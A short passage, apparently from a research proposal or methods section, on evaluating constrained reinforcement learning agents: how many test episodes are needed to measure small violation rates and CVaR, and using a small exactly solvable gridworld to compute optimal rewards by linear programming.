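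Measuring a small violation rate takes many test episodes. With 100 episodes, the standard error of a 2% rate is 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 2% from 4%. Reducing it to 0.2 points takes 4,900 episodes. At least when episodes are short, simulating that many takes little compute compared with training these agents for a million or more steps. Estimating CVaR may take even more episodes if the worst ones vary greatly in cost.

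Finally, at least one task should be small enough to solve exactly. IcyLake would work because it has 16 cells, its costs are whole numbers, and whoever writes the simulation knows the transition probabilities. For a fixed maximum number of steps, the linear programs described earlier would give the best possible reward under each constraint. The chance constraint would need one program, and CVaR would need six, one for each threshold from 0 to 5. The difference between the two optimal rewards would show how much reward is lost by choosing CVaR, and any shortfall between a trained agent's reward and the optimum for its constraint would come from the algorithm.
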